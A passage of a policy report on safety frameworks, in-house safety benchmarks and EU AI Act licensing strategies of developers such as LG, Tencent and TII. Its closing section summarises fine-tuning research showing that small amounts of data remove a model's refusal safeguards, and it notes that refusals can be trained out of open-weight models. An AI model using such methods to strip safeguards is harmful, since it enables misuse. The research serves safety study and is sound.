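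LG also reviews its research projects for ethical risks. In 2025 it assessed about 60 projects and identified 219 potential risks, for which it says it planned remedies. An ethics committee of company executives makes the final decisions. These figures show that the reviews took place, but not whether they had enough authority to make LG cancel or redesign a project.

Legal exposure seems to have been a stronger motive for another part of the system, an AI agent called EXAONE Nexus that LG built to trace training datasets back to their origins and look for legal problems. LG was worried that open-source datasets that looked safe for commercial use could have licensing conflicts or a history of infringement, according to *Legal risks in AI training data drove LG to build data-governance system* (Lee, 2026). LG reports that the agent traced datasets with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 64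 percent for human lawyers, and worked 45 times faster. The tool would help LG meet the AI Act's copyright duty, but LG had enough reason to build it without the Act.

### What a score on a developer's own test can show

LG turned its taxonomy into a test, KGC-Safety, with 2,260 items, an average of ten per risk. The items include attempts to trick the model, long conversations and questions in several languages. The first K-EXAONE scored 96.1 percent. For K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research published an average score across KGC-Safety and a second test, ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive situations.

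| Model | Country | Average on the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 89.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Max | China | 65.2 |

The fall from 96.1 to 94.6 does not mean that the second model is less safe, because the newer figure includes another test.

The main problem with LG's score of 96.1 percent is that LG chose the 2,260 test items. If they were a random sample of the questions that matter, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* calls KGC-Safety an in-house benchmark, and the company's AI Safety Task Force both develops the taxonomy and improves the safety of the EXAONE models. The people who decide what the test covers therefore also prepare the model for it. Even if nobody cheats, a team naturally works on the problems it has listed, and those it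 overlooks will be missing from both its safety work and the test.

The comparison with Chinese models has a related weakness. LG says K-EXAONE's advantage was clearest on Korean matters and future risks, where many global models were weaker. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, has had little reason to learn what Korean law forbids. The gap is useful to a Korean ministry choosing a model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's model is more likely to help with a cyberattack.

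An average can also hide a concentrated failure. If each item is scored pass or fail, a score of 96.1 percent means the model failed about 88 items. Those failures would be minor if they were scattered across the taxonomy, but they could also include every question on eight of the 226 risks, and a buyer would want to know which risks those were.

A test that scores a model's answers measures whether it will help with harmful requests, while G42's thresholds concern whether it is able to. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses would get full marks on a test of answers. Users can often train the refusals out of an open-weight model such as K-EXAONE, so testing what it is able to do is at least as important. A model that refused everything could also score well on a test of answers unless the test penalised needless refusals, which Cohere's framework treats as a possible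 harm in themselves.

LG can use the score to check whether a new version is worse than the last one, provided it keeps the test the same, and to find subjects that need more work before a launch. An outsider could learn much more if another organisation wrote new questions from the same taxonomy and LG's engineers did not see them in advance.

### Reports, certificates and the Delhi commitments

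Developers have other voluntary schemes to choose from, and these also differ mainly in what somebody else checks.

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, after talks that began in Hiroshima. Since February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. Japanese companies were prominent in the first round, including NTT, Rakuten and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo developer of language models. The questionnaire makes companies' practices easier to compare and would put a false answer on the public record, but the OECD does not test the models or fail any company.

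ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. An outside certification body checks that these exist and work in whatever part of the business the organisation has put forward. The standard sets no threshold that a model itself must meet, so a company could hold a valid certificate and release a model that gives detailed help with malware, if it had assessed that risk by its own procedures and accepted it.

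A certificate from an outside body may still rely on an assessor with ties to the developer. LG Electronics' home hub, ThinQ On, was the first AI product to receive an ethics certificate from the engineering association IEEE. LG AI Research, which belongs to the same group as LG Electronics and is an authorised assessor for the scheme, carried out the assessment.

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, companies including Sarvam and leading American developers agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI and to improve evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. Better tests in Tamil or Bengali could expose failures that an English test would miss. The Delhi commitments contain no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no promise to withhold a model, so they do not replace the ones made at Seoul.

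### Do the documents cost anything?

A company can publish a safety framework in a few months, earn some goodwill from governments and customers, and then release exactly what it would have released anyway. To show that the framework constrains the company, one needs either an outside test that the company might have failed or a release that it delayed or changed.

The outside tests on record mostly concern things other than dangerous capabilities. Cohere's models go through independent security testing, and in 2026 Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which the US government requires of cloud services that handle some of its most sensitive unclassified data. The authorisation process is demanding, and completing it made it easier for federal agencies to buy Cohere's models. It assesses how well data and systems are protected, but not whether a model could help make a weapon.

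In April 2024, Naver let participants in a red-teaming challenge attack language models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, bias and illegal content. South Korea's national contest also included outside safety tests, but no team was eliminated because of them. G42 instead tests models itself. According to Intelligent CIO Middle East, the company's X-Risks Leaderboard ranks models by their risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard is a sign of some investment in safety, but if it includes G42's own models, the company is assessing itself.

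There is no well-documented case in which G42, Naver, Cohere or LG held back a model because of its framework. This is weak evidence that the frameworks are empty, because a threshold for biological weapons should not stop a model that is too weak to help make one. As long as these developers' models stay well behind the frontier, a good framework and an empty one would lead to the same releases. Published test results could show the difference. If G42 reported how close its newest model had come to the biological threshold, and let an outside laboratory repeat the test, readers could see that the company was using the threshold.

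The record of broken or abandoned promises supports scepticism about voluntary frameworks. TII did not publish a framework, Cohere published one without the thresholds it had promised, and Naver removed its clearest rule against releasing a dangerous system. None of them seems to have faced any consequences. The leading American developers now have slightly more to lose. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The middle-power developers are too small to be covered by that law, so their frameworks remain promises that they can rewrite at will.

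Naver and LG do spend some money on safety. Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and LG employs people to maintain its taxonomy and review projects. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better at improving a company's internal practice than at helping outsiders hold it to account. That fits LG and Naver well, because both designed their systems around the problems their own services are likely to cause.

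Developers probably adopt these frameworks more because of customers than because of foreign regulators. Cohere's announcement of its framework (2025) begins with businesses' need to protect their intellectual property and customer data. G42's motives are harder to separate, because it connected its own framework to its Seoul pledge but may also have wanted to reassure its American suppliers.

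## Withdrawing a model from a market or barring users there

A developer can avoid most of the AI Act's duties by keeping its model out of the EU. It can choose not to launch there, delay the launch, withdraw the model, block European users technically, or publish the model under a licence that excludes Europe. European customers may notice only that the model is unavailable, but the five options leave different evidence.

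| What the developer does | What an outsider can see | Possible reason other than AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Never launches | No European prices, contracts or sales staff | It has no customers there |
| Launches late | European release dates trail those elsewhere | It is short of chips, translators or local partners |
| Withdraws | Existing users lose the service | The product was losing money |
| Blocks users technically | European connections, phone numbers or payments fail | It wants to limit fraud or support costs |
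| Excludes Europe in the licence | A clause in the licence, though the files may still download | Its lawyers are worried about another law |

Sales in neighbouring markets are a good test of whether a developer is staying out of the EU because of its law. Britain and Switzerland have customers much like those in the EU, but the AI Act does not apply there. If a Japanese developer sells its chatbot in London and Zurich but not in Paris, EU law is a likely reason. A developer that sells in none of the three probably has no European business.

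### Absences that have little to do with the AI Act

When a regulator keeps an AI service out of Europe, the cause may be a law other than the AI Act. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) lists several services that American companies delayed or withheld. Meta held back Threads, its rival to Twitter, because the EU's competition law for large platforms limited its use of data from Instagram. Apple kept its new AI features from EU customers and blamed the same law. In Italy, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

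All three absences were temporary and ended within a year. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks, Threads reached the EU five months after its American launch, and Apple's features came to European iPhones in spring 2025.

Events outside Europe can also make a model unavailable there. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of a model to the United States, and Anthropic switched off two models worldwide after a US order. Europeans who lost access that month could easily have mistaken EU rules for the cause.

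The Centre for European Reform argues that digital companies have little to gain by leaving. Serving an extra user costs them almost nothing, so a company that leaves Europe loses revenue without freeing up anything it could sell elsewhere. Meta earned 22 percent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 percent. The think tank adds that many companies that threatened to leave or to hold back new services later backed down.

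This argument is weaker for a developer of language models, because every answer uses computing power. If Sarvam has enough chips to serve only a limited number of people, each European user takes capacity from an Indian one. Sarvam could therefore stay out of Europe for purely commercial reasons, even if compliance were free.

### Tencent's exclusion of Europe and South Korea

A licence that excludes Europe is better evidence of a deliberate choice than a model's absence from the European market. The best-documented precedent comes from China. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, publishes the weights of its Hunyuan models, which generate text, pictures, video and 3D objects.

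Tencent's licence for an image model of May 2024, reproduced in its *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025), allowed use worldwide. But by December, the licence for HunyuanVideo opened by stating that it did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In the forum post *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, a user in the EU, quoted that line and asked whether Europeans could put videos made with the model on YouTube. Tencent (2025) repeated the exclusion in January for a model that makes 3D objects.

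In its September licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, Tencent (2025) defines a "Territory" that covers the whole world except those three places. People inside the Territory can use, change and share the model for free, but they may not use the model or its output outside it. On a literal reading, an advertising agency in Tokyo could make a picture with the model but could not show it in Paris.

The licence gives no reason for the exclusion. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, between the worldwide licence and the restricted one, may explain why Tencent excluded the EU, but not why it excluded Britain and South Korea. Britain had no comparable AI law, and South Korea's National Assembly did not pass the AI Basic Act until 26 December 2024, about three weeks after HunyuanVideo came out. Tencent may have been anticipating the Korean law. It may also have been worried about data protection,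 which is strict in all three places, although it did not exclude Japan, whose data protection law the EU also recognises as adequate.

Tencent also stayed in Europe, which shows that a company can exclude Europeans from one product while offering them another. Its published service agreement for QClaw, an AI application, names a Dutch subsidiary as the company that contracts with users in the EU, Britain and Switzerland.

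### How Tencent dropped the exclusion

In April 2026 Tencent published a preview of Hy3, a language model with 295 billion parameters, under its own community licence. The full version followed on 6 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Tencent's *Hy3*. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* describes the change of licence as a reversal that removed geographical restrictions. On the model's Hugging Face discussion page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for "removing the EU license blocks".

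The new licence differs from the old Hunyuan terms in much more than geography.

| | Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence, September 2025 | Apache 2.0, used for Hy3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where people may use the model | Everywhere except the EU, the UK and South Korea | Everywhere |
| Companies with over 100 million monthly users | Need Tencent's permission | Need no permission |
| Using output to improve other AI models | Forbidden, except for Hunyuan models and their derivatives | Allowed |
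| Harmful uses | Bans malware, military use and high-stakes automated decisions, among others | No list of banned uses |
| Disputes | Hong Kong law and courts | No law or court named |

Europeans gained the right to use the model, but Tencent also dropped its contractual ban on using it for malware or military purposes. Such bans are hard to enforce, so the loss to safety is probably small. Still, a licence can become more acceptable under the AI Act's open-source rules while restricting users less.

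Tencent has not explained why it dropped the exclusion. In its July launch announcement, Tencent called Apache 2.0 "commercially friendly" and said that developers worldwide could use the model. In August, Tencent (2026) attributed the choice to its commitment to "model openness". Neither announcement mentions the old restriction.

Users had complained about the Hunyuan terms. *License...?*, a post on Hugging Face, called them a liability even for casual use and urged Tencent to change them. Tencent was also looking for business abroad, and its August announcement names the South Korean e-commerce company Cafe24 as a partner that would offer Hy3 to its customers. A ban on using the model in South Korea would have made it hard to recruit partners there.

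The timing makes it less likely that Tencent had excluded Europeans mainly out of fear of the AI Office. It opened Hy3 to them four weeks before the office gained the power to fine model providers. A company avoiding enforcement would have kept the exclusion at that point, or added one. Entering the market also brought few duties. With 21 billion active parameters, Hy3 would have needed about 79 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold for safety duties. If it is below the threshold, its Apache licence means that Tencent only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

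### Meta's narrower exclusion

Meta, an American company, set a precedent in September 2024 with Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models. Its terms barred individuals living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, from using the two models that could interpret images. They could still use the text-only models. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, but its main dispute with regulators at the time was over data protection, because it wanted to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

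Meta's clause depends on who the user is, whereas Tencent's depends on where the use takes place. Meta's terms exempted users of finished products, so a company in Texas could build a product on the restricted models and offer it to people in Berlin, which Tencent's terms would not have allowed.

Under the AI Act, the Commission accepts an exclusion only if it also covers products meant for the EU. Meta's clause would probably fail this test, while Tencent's would come much closer to passing. Both companies wrote their clauses before the Commission published the test in July 2025, but a developer that copies Meta's wording today could wrongly believe it has no duties as a provider.

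### What a valid exclusion does

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, the provider's duties can pass to a company outside the EU that builds the model into a product for Europe.

When a developer excludes the EU from a model's market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there can take on duties that it can't perform. If a Taiwanese firm builds such a model into a translation app and sells the app in Germany, it counts as the model's provider and must publish a summary of training data that it has never seen. Unless the licence is open-source, it must also document how somebody else trained the model. The European Commission limits the duties of a company that heavily retrains a model to the retraining itself, but offers no such relief to a company that takes over an excluded model unchanged. The Taiwanese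 firm would need the developer's records, and a developer that excluded the EU to avoid the AI Act would have little reason to share them.

A licence that excludes the EU also does not count as free and open-source. Territorial restrictions are not on the Commission's list of disqualifying terms, but its general definitions rule them out, since even security checks may not unfairly discriminate by country of origin.

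Excluding the EU is therefore risky for a developer below the safety threshold. Under Apache 2.0, it would owe a copyright policy and a training-content summary. A successful exclusion would remove both duties, but if the exclusion failed, the developer would owe both, along with the duties that an open-source licence would have removed.

### Does a worldwide upload still count?

A developer in Seoul that uploads its weights to Hugging Face under a licence excluding the EU, but does not block downloads there, is taking a risk. The European Commission's guidelines do not settle whether such a licence is enough to keep the model outside EU rules. The Commission wrote its rule on exclusions for a developer that supplies a particular company outside the EU, not for one that offers its model to everyone.

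Uploading a model to a public repository arguably places it on the EU market even if the licence bars users there. The Commission normally treats uploads to public repositories this way, and people in the EU can download the file as easily as anyone else, whatever the licence says. The Commission also says it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply, and it would fall well short of that if developers could escape the rules by adding one sentence to a licence.

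The opposing argument is that the law defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a licence that forbids both suggests that the developer is not doing so. The Commission cites the same definition in a footnote to its rule on exclusions. This suggests that it thinks an exclusion works because the developer has not supplied the EU market at all, and that reasoning would also apply to an upload. The test for online sellers in the Commission's handbook on product law, which is whether they target EU buyers, supports the same conclusion.

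The second argument is probably better when the developer's conduct matches its licence. A developer that refuses European customers, offers no paid support there and blocks European downloads where it can has a good case. Its case is much weaker if it advertises its model's ability in German and French, or sells hosting to a company in Lyon. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, so a cautious developer would block downloads as well as change its licence.

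### How excluded models reach Europe anyway

When a company blocks Europeans from a model on its own servers, some will get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. The company can close their accounts when it notices, but a developer that has published its model's weights has no such control over who uses them.

Copies of a model spread quickly to other sites. Tencent's notice for HunyuanVideo, including the territorial restriction, also appears on a code server that Tencent does not run. That copy includes the licence, but the next person to copy the files might leave it out. People also publish modified versions under new names. Tencent's terms extend the restriction to those versions, but a European who finds one on an unfamiliar site may never learn of it.

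Outsiders cannot tell how many Europeans ignore a licence clause that bars them from using a model. The page for Tencent's *Hy3 preview* shows 60,712 downloads in one month but does not break them down by country. Only Tencent could enforce its licence, and under the Hunyuan terms it would have to do so in a Hong Kong court. The AI Office has no power to enforce a private licence on a developer's behalf.

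Responsibility for the model then depends on how it arrived.

| Route into the EU | Who is responsible for the model under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A company outside the EU builds it into a product sold there | That company, if the exclusion was clear |
| A German company downloads it against the licence and sells an app | Unclear: the developer or the German company |
| A foreign cloud company hosts it for European customers | Unclear, because the host did not develop the model |
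| A private person runs it at home | Probably nobody |

The German company is responsible for its app in any case, but it is less clear who is responsible for the model inside it. The Commission treats a developer that supplies a company in the EU as the provider, but this developer refused to supply anyone there. The cloud company fits the role of provider even less, because it neither developed the model nor had someone else develop it.

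These gaps matter most for a model above the threshold for safety duties. If the exclusion is valid and nobody builds the model into a European product, no one has to assess its risks for the AI Office or report serious incidents. Yet the exclusion doesn't make people in Europe safer, because a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a hospital in Munich.

### Avoidance, "avoision" and evasion

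*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that complies with the letter of the AI Act but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. The paper divides avoision into three groups, according to whether a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or fall into a category with lighter duties.

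When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers escaped the law's scope by using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues rely on comparisons like this because they found little evidence of companies escaping the scope of the AI Act itself. They also warn that courts could close some of the gaps they describe.

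Their definition covers only the middle column of the following table. The other two columns show conduct on either side of it.

| Group | Ordinary avoidance | Avoision | Unlawful evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does no business in the EU and tries to keep the model out | Excludes the EU on paper but profits from European use | Sells in the EU and hides it from the AI Office |
| Exemptions | Releases a useful model under a real open-source licence | Meets the licence test but releases a model few others can run | Knowingly claims an exemption it does not qualify for |
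| Categories | Trains a smaller model because customers need no more | Chooses tests that make the model look less capable | Reports a false figure for training compute |

Yew and colleagues do not discuss licences that exclude a territory, but such a licence could belong in any of the three columns of the first row. The wording may be identical in each case, so to classify a licence, an outsider has to look at what the developer does when it discovers European users. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers make clear that a company cannot escape the Act by ignoring illegitimate use of its products. That change would mainly affect developers who exclude Europe in the licence but do nothing to enforce the exclusion.

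A company can also keep selling in Europe but try to shift its duties to its customers, a kind of manoeuvre that Yew and colleagues call "finger-pointing". In its *AI Service Terms* (2026), Tencent Cloud disclaims the role of "provider" for customers' products under both the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. It also forbids customers to use the service in high-risk systems. A German customer that builds an app on the service may well be the app's provider. But if Tencent offers Hy3 in Germany, it remains the provider of the model, because the EU's Act assigns that role by what a company does and a contract cannot change it.

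### Whether a middle-power developer would want an exclusion

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 and Cohere's Command A+ are available under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limit, so the licence does not bar Europeans from using either model. For a model under a developer's own licence, the summary page may not be enough, so a reader has to check the full text and any separate acceptable use policy. Tencent's page for the Hy3 preview describes the weights as open source and names the licence, but does not mention any geographical restriction.

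Most of the Korean teams would gain little from excluding the EU. An open-source model below the safety threshold needs only two documents, which might cost about €150,000 for a model like A.X K2. To save that money, its team would have to give up its open-source status in a national contest that rewards openness. It would also lose European companies that might have tried the free model and later paid for support.

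The incentive is stronger for a developer that expects to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, because it would then have continuing safety duties whatever the model's licence. It is also stronger for one that trained on web pages whose owners had opted out, because paperwork could not fix that. If a developer in either position sold its model in the UK and Switzerland but excluded the EU, that would be fairly strong evidence that it was avoiding the AI Act.

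## Releasing open weights and building on other developers' weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights is still subject to the AI Act but may have fewer duties. If the model is below the safety threshold, releasing it under a free and open-source licence removes three duties. A licence that forbids commercial use does not remove any.

If developers published weights mainly to get round the Act, they would choose licences that qualify for the exemption. The four Korean contest teams faced the same European rules in July 2026 but chose different licences, according to *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026).

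| Model | Licence | Commercial use | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Very likely |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Very likely |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage's own, adapted from Apache 2.0 | Allowed, but derived models must carry the name Solar and a "Built with Solar" notice | Probable |
| Motif 3 Beta | Motif's own | Only with Motif's written permission | No |

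Upstage's naming rule probably doesn't affect its exemption, because the European Commission accepts terms that ensure attribution. Motif's licence does disqualify it from the exemption. With 13 billion active parameters, Motif 3 Beta would need about 128 trillion training tokens to reach the safety threshold, so the licence is almost certainly the only reason it would have the three extra duties in Europe. Either Motif cared more about controlling commercial use than keeping the exemption, or it wasn't thinking about Europe at all.

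A simpler reason to publish weights is to reach users abroad. A start-up in Seoul with no European sales staff can offer its model to an engineer in Stuttgart for almost nothing, and the engineer pays for the computers that run it. Some of these users may later buy support.

A company that chose Apache 2.0 to get the Act's exemption must have studied the Act, and would know that every developer still needs a copyright policy and a training-content summary. If it has published neither, it probably chose the license to attract users.

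### LG's move to Apache 2.0

LG's earlier licences were much stricter. An early EXAONE licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, allows only research. LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, which covered EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, also allowed educational use but still required a separate agreement for any commercial use. Users could not develop competing models with EXAONE, and had to begin the name of any modified version with "EXAONE". LG could end the licence at any time, and the user then had to destroy every copy and confirm this in writing.

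LG's licence for EXAONE 4.0 was too restrictive to qualify for the open-source exemption. It also applied worldwide, so it didn't keep the model out of Europe. LG had accepted the longer list of duties in return for control over the model, even though LG earned nothing from most of the people who downloaded it.

LG released the first K-EXAONE in January 2026 under another of its own licences. It released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0 on 31 July, when the Korean teams were all publishing models for the contest's second round. The contest seems to explain the timing, although the release came two days before the AI Office gained its power to impose fines. SK Telecom had used Apache 2.0 since the first round, and the government favoured openness.

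The choice of languages also suggests that LG wanted more users. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* lists Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese. For the second model, LG AI Research added French, Italian, Portuguese and Polish, and a representative called the expansion a foundation for serving "not only Korea but also global markets". French and Portuguese have many speakers in Africa and Brazil, but Polish is hard to explain unless LG wanted users in Poland. LG probably wouldn't have added it if it were trying to avoid European regulators.

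LG AI Research published K-EXAONE 2.0's weights, a technical report, benchmark results, instructions for running the model and a list of its limitations. The model card has no training-content summary, copyright policy or European representative. If the exemption applies, LG needs only the summary and the copyright policy. If LG has not published a summary elsewhere, it is in breach of a duty that has applied since the day it released the model.

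The technical reports are a poor substitute. The report for the first K-EXAONE covers data compliance in one paragraph, which describes legal reviews throughout development and refers readers to an older report and LG's ethics principles. It mentions web text, synthetic data and material from a Korean public agency, but doesn't name the websites. LG probably has most of the missing information, since it built EXAONE Nexus to trace its datasets.

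LG's next release may again be subject to the longer list of requirements. In November, LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version, to developers and companies through a free API, as 황 (2026) reports in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*. Users get a key from LG's own platform. If LG offers the model in Europe only through this API and doesn't release the weights, it can't rely on an exemption that requires public weights. It would then need documentation and a representative, even though access to the model is free.

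Even a fully open LG model could eventually cross the safety threshold and lose the exemption. Woohyung Lim, the institute's co-president, calls the jump in size strategically necessary to compete with frontier models (박, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*).

### TII's licences and use policy

In 2023, TII first asked commercial users of Falcon 40B for royalties, then switched to the more open Apache 2.0 licence within days. But that September it released the larger Falcon 180B on tighter terms. The Falcon 180B licence lets a company build the model into a finished product, such as a legal research tool, but a cloud company that wants to sell direct access to it must apply for a separate licence (TII, 2024).

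TII left out the hosting restriction when it released Falcon 2 11B in May 2024, Falcon Mamba 7B in August and Falcon 3 in December. The licences for these models grant permanent and irrevocable rights, but users must follow the latest version of a separate use policy, which TII can change at any time. They must also impose the policy on anyone they pass the model to.

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 is very short. It bans four things:

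- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- defaming, disparaging or harassing others

The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions, and the ban on harming children easily counts as one. The ban on disparagement may not, because it would arguably stop a satirist in Lisbon from using Falcon to mock a minister. TII's freedom to rewrite the policy is a larger problem, because the Commission wants a licence to guarantee that the developer will not use its intellectual property to restrict use later. Falcon 3 has a stronger claim to the exemption than Falcon 180B, but it may still not qualify.

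This also makes it unlikely that TII wrote the licence with the AI Act's exemption in mind. Dropping the hosting restriction brought the licence closer to qualifying, but a lawyer aiming for the exemption would also have fixed the use policy, or gone back to Apache 2.0.

TII has been more open than LG about data. In 2023 it published a 600-billion-token extract of RefinedWeb, the filtered web collection used to train its early Falcon models, and researchers can search the extract for particular texts. TII must still publish a summary of the training data, using the Commission's template, for each model that remains on the EU market.

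The next table assumes that all four models are on the EU market and that their developers released them in the course of a commercial activity.

| | EXAONE 4.0 | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Falcon 180B | Falcon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | July 2026 | September 2023 | December 2024 |
| Main limit in the licence | Research and education only | None | Permission needed to sell hosted access | Use policy that TII can change |
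| Copyright policy and training-content summary | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Documentation and EU representative | Required | Not required | Probably required | Uncertain |
| Deadline | August 2027 | On release | August 2027 | August 2027 |

Developers of the older models also do not have to retrain them where that is impossible, or reconstruct data records that no longer exist, but they must disclose and justify each gap in the copyright policy and the summary.

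Outsiders can't check either company's training data from the weights alone. The European Open Source AI Index's *EXAONE* (2026), a Dutch-funded assessment, found downloadable weights for EXAONE 4.0.1 but no training data, training code or datasheet. Without these, a publisher can't find out whether LG trained the model on her articles, although researchers can still test how it behaves.

### Regional models built on American, Chinese and French ones

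Many developers skip the most expensive stage of training by downloading another company's weights. Some continue training the model on text in their own languages, a method called continued pre-training, while others only fine-tune it on example conversations. The table gives one version from each of five projects. The percentages show the number of tokens used for further training as a share of the number used to train the base model.

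| Model | Base | Further training | Share of the base's tokens | Published work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 8B (Singapore) | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 billion tokens | 1.3% | A warning that the model has no safety alignment |
| Latam-GPT (led from Chile) | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | Corpus of roughly 300 billion tokens | About 2% | Left largely to those who build applications on it |
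| Fanar Prime 9B (Qatar) | Google's Gemma 2 9B | Nearly 1 trillion tokens | About 12% | Safety training, and later a separate filter |
| Sarvam-M (India) | Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not comparable | Release results cover languages, mathematics and code |
| Lugha-Llama 8B (African languages) | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | About 10 billion tokens | 0.07% | Paper tests language, knowledge and reasoning |

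*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Singapore trained the SEA-LION model on 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil. AI Singapore has since built other versions on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In the model card for version 3, it tells users to do their own safety training. That is honest, but a small company in Phnom Penh that picked SEA-LION because it couldn't train its own model is unlikely to have a safety team.

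Latam-GPT's coordinator, the Chilean research centre CENIA, presents it as a foundation for other people's services, not as a rival to ChatGPT. Lugha-Llama is a research model by Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025). Adding English educational pages to its African-language training text improved its results on African-language tests. The model continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests, so the absence of a safety report matters less than it would for a public chatbot.

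Qatar's Fanar has the most safety work of the five. Its developers also built FanarGuard, a filter trained on about 468,000 pairs of prompts and answers in Arabic and English. It scores answers for harmlessness and cultural fit. An answer about alcohol, for example, can be harmless by an American company's standards but unsuitable for a Qatari school.

Some of these projects could not have entered South Korea's national contest, which required teams to train their models from scratch. Starting from another developer's weights is a reasonable choice for languages with little text, since 10 billion tokens are too few to train a capable model on their own. But the resulting model is still subject to the base model's licence and still relies on its training data, including any data that the original developer should not have used.

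### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act leaves open how much someone must change a model before becoming responsible for it. The European Commission considers the modifier to be the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

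For a dense model that keeps its size, the parameters cancel out:

share = (6 × P × D₂) / (6 × P × D₁) = D₂ / D₁

P is the number of parameters, D₁ the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the further training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 200 billion that AI Singapore added come to about 1.3 percent of the original. AI Singapore would need 5 trillion tokens, 25 times as many, to reach a third. Fanar Prime is much closer, because its developers used more text and Google had trained Gemma 2 9B on only 8 trillion tokens, but it is still well below a third.

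These projects therefore probably don't have a provider's duties for the modified model, even if Europeans download it. They may still have duties for any finished application they offer in the EU.

As leading developers train on more data, a regional developer can modify their models more without becoming a provider. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and an ambitious Arabic project could collect a third of that, about 670 billion. A third of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3 is 12 trillion, more than exists in most languages. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the test today and calls the test forward-looking.

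The Commission sets a different limit for modifiers that neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute. The limit is a third of the general-purpose threshold, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, unless the original is a systemic-risk model, in which case it is a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The two methods can give opposite answers for the same work. If Latam-GPT's developers trained all 70 billion parameters once on 300 billion tokens, they used about 1.3×10^23 FLOP. That is about 6 percent of the normal limit, which is a third of the 6.3×10^24 FLOP used to train Llama. If Meta's figures had been neither published nor possible to estimate, the same work would have been almost four times the 3.3×10^22 limit. Regional developers therefore have a legal reason to choose a base model whose developer publishes its training figures.

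A developer whose changes exceed the threshold only has to document those changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary only have to cover the data it added. It may also need a European representative. If the base model is a systemic-risk model, the developer also takes on the safety duties.

Compute is a sensible measure of how much a modifier may have taught a model, but it poorly reflects what the modifier may have removed. The Commission expects large modifications to change a model's risks in ways the original developer can't foresee, and it treats small ones as unlikely to matter. Fine-tuning experiments give good reason to doubt the assumption about small modifications.

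### What further training does to safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model on ordinary instruction data. They gave the model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from about 0.3 percent to 16 percent after fine-tuning on one popular dataset, and to almost 19 percent after fine-tuning on another. When the researchers deliberately used harmful examples, very little data was enough to remove most of the model's safeguards.

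All of these changes used far less than a third of Llama 2's training compute, so anyone who made them would not become a provider under the Commission's rule of thumb. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's risk. But that argument would matter mainly for systemic-risk models, because the Act's model safety duties apply only to them.

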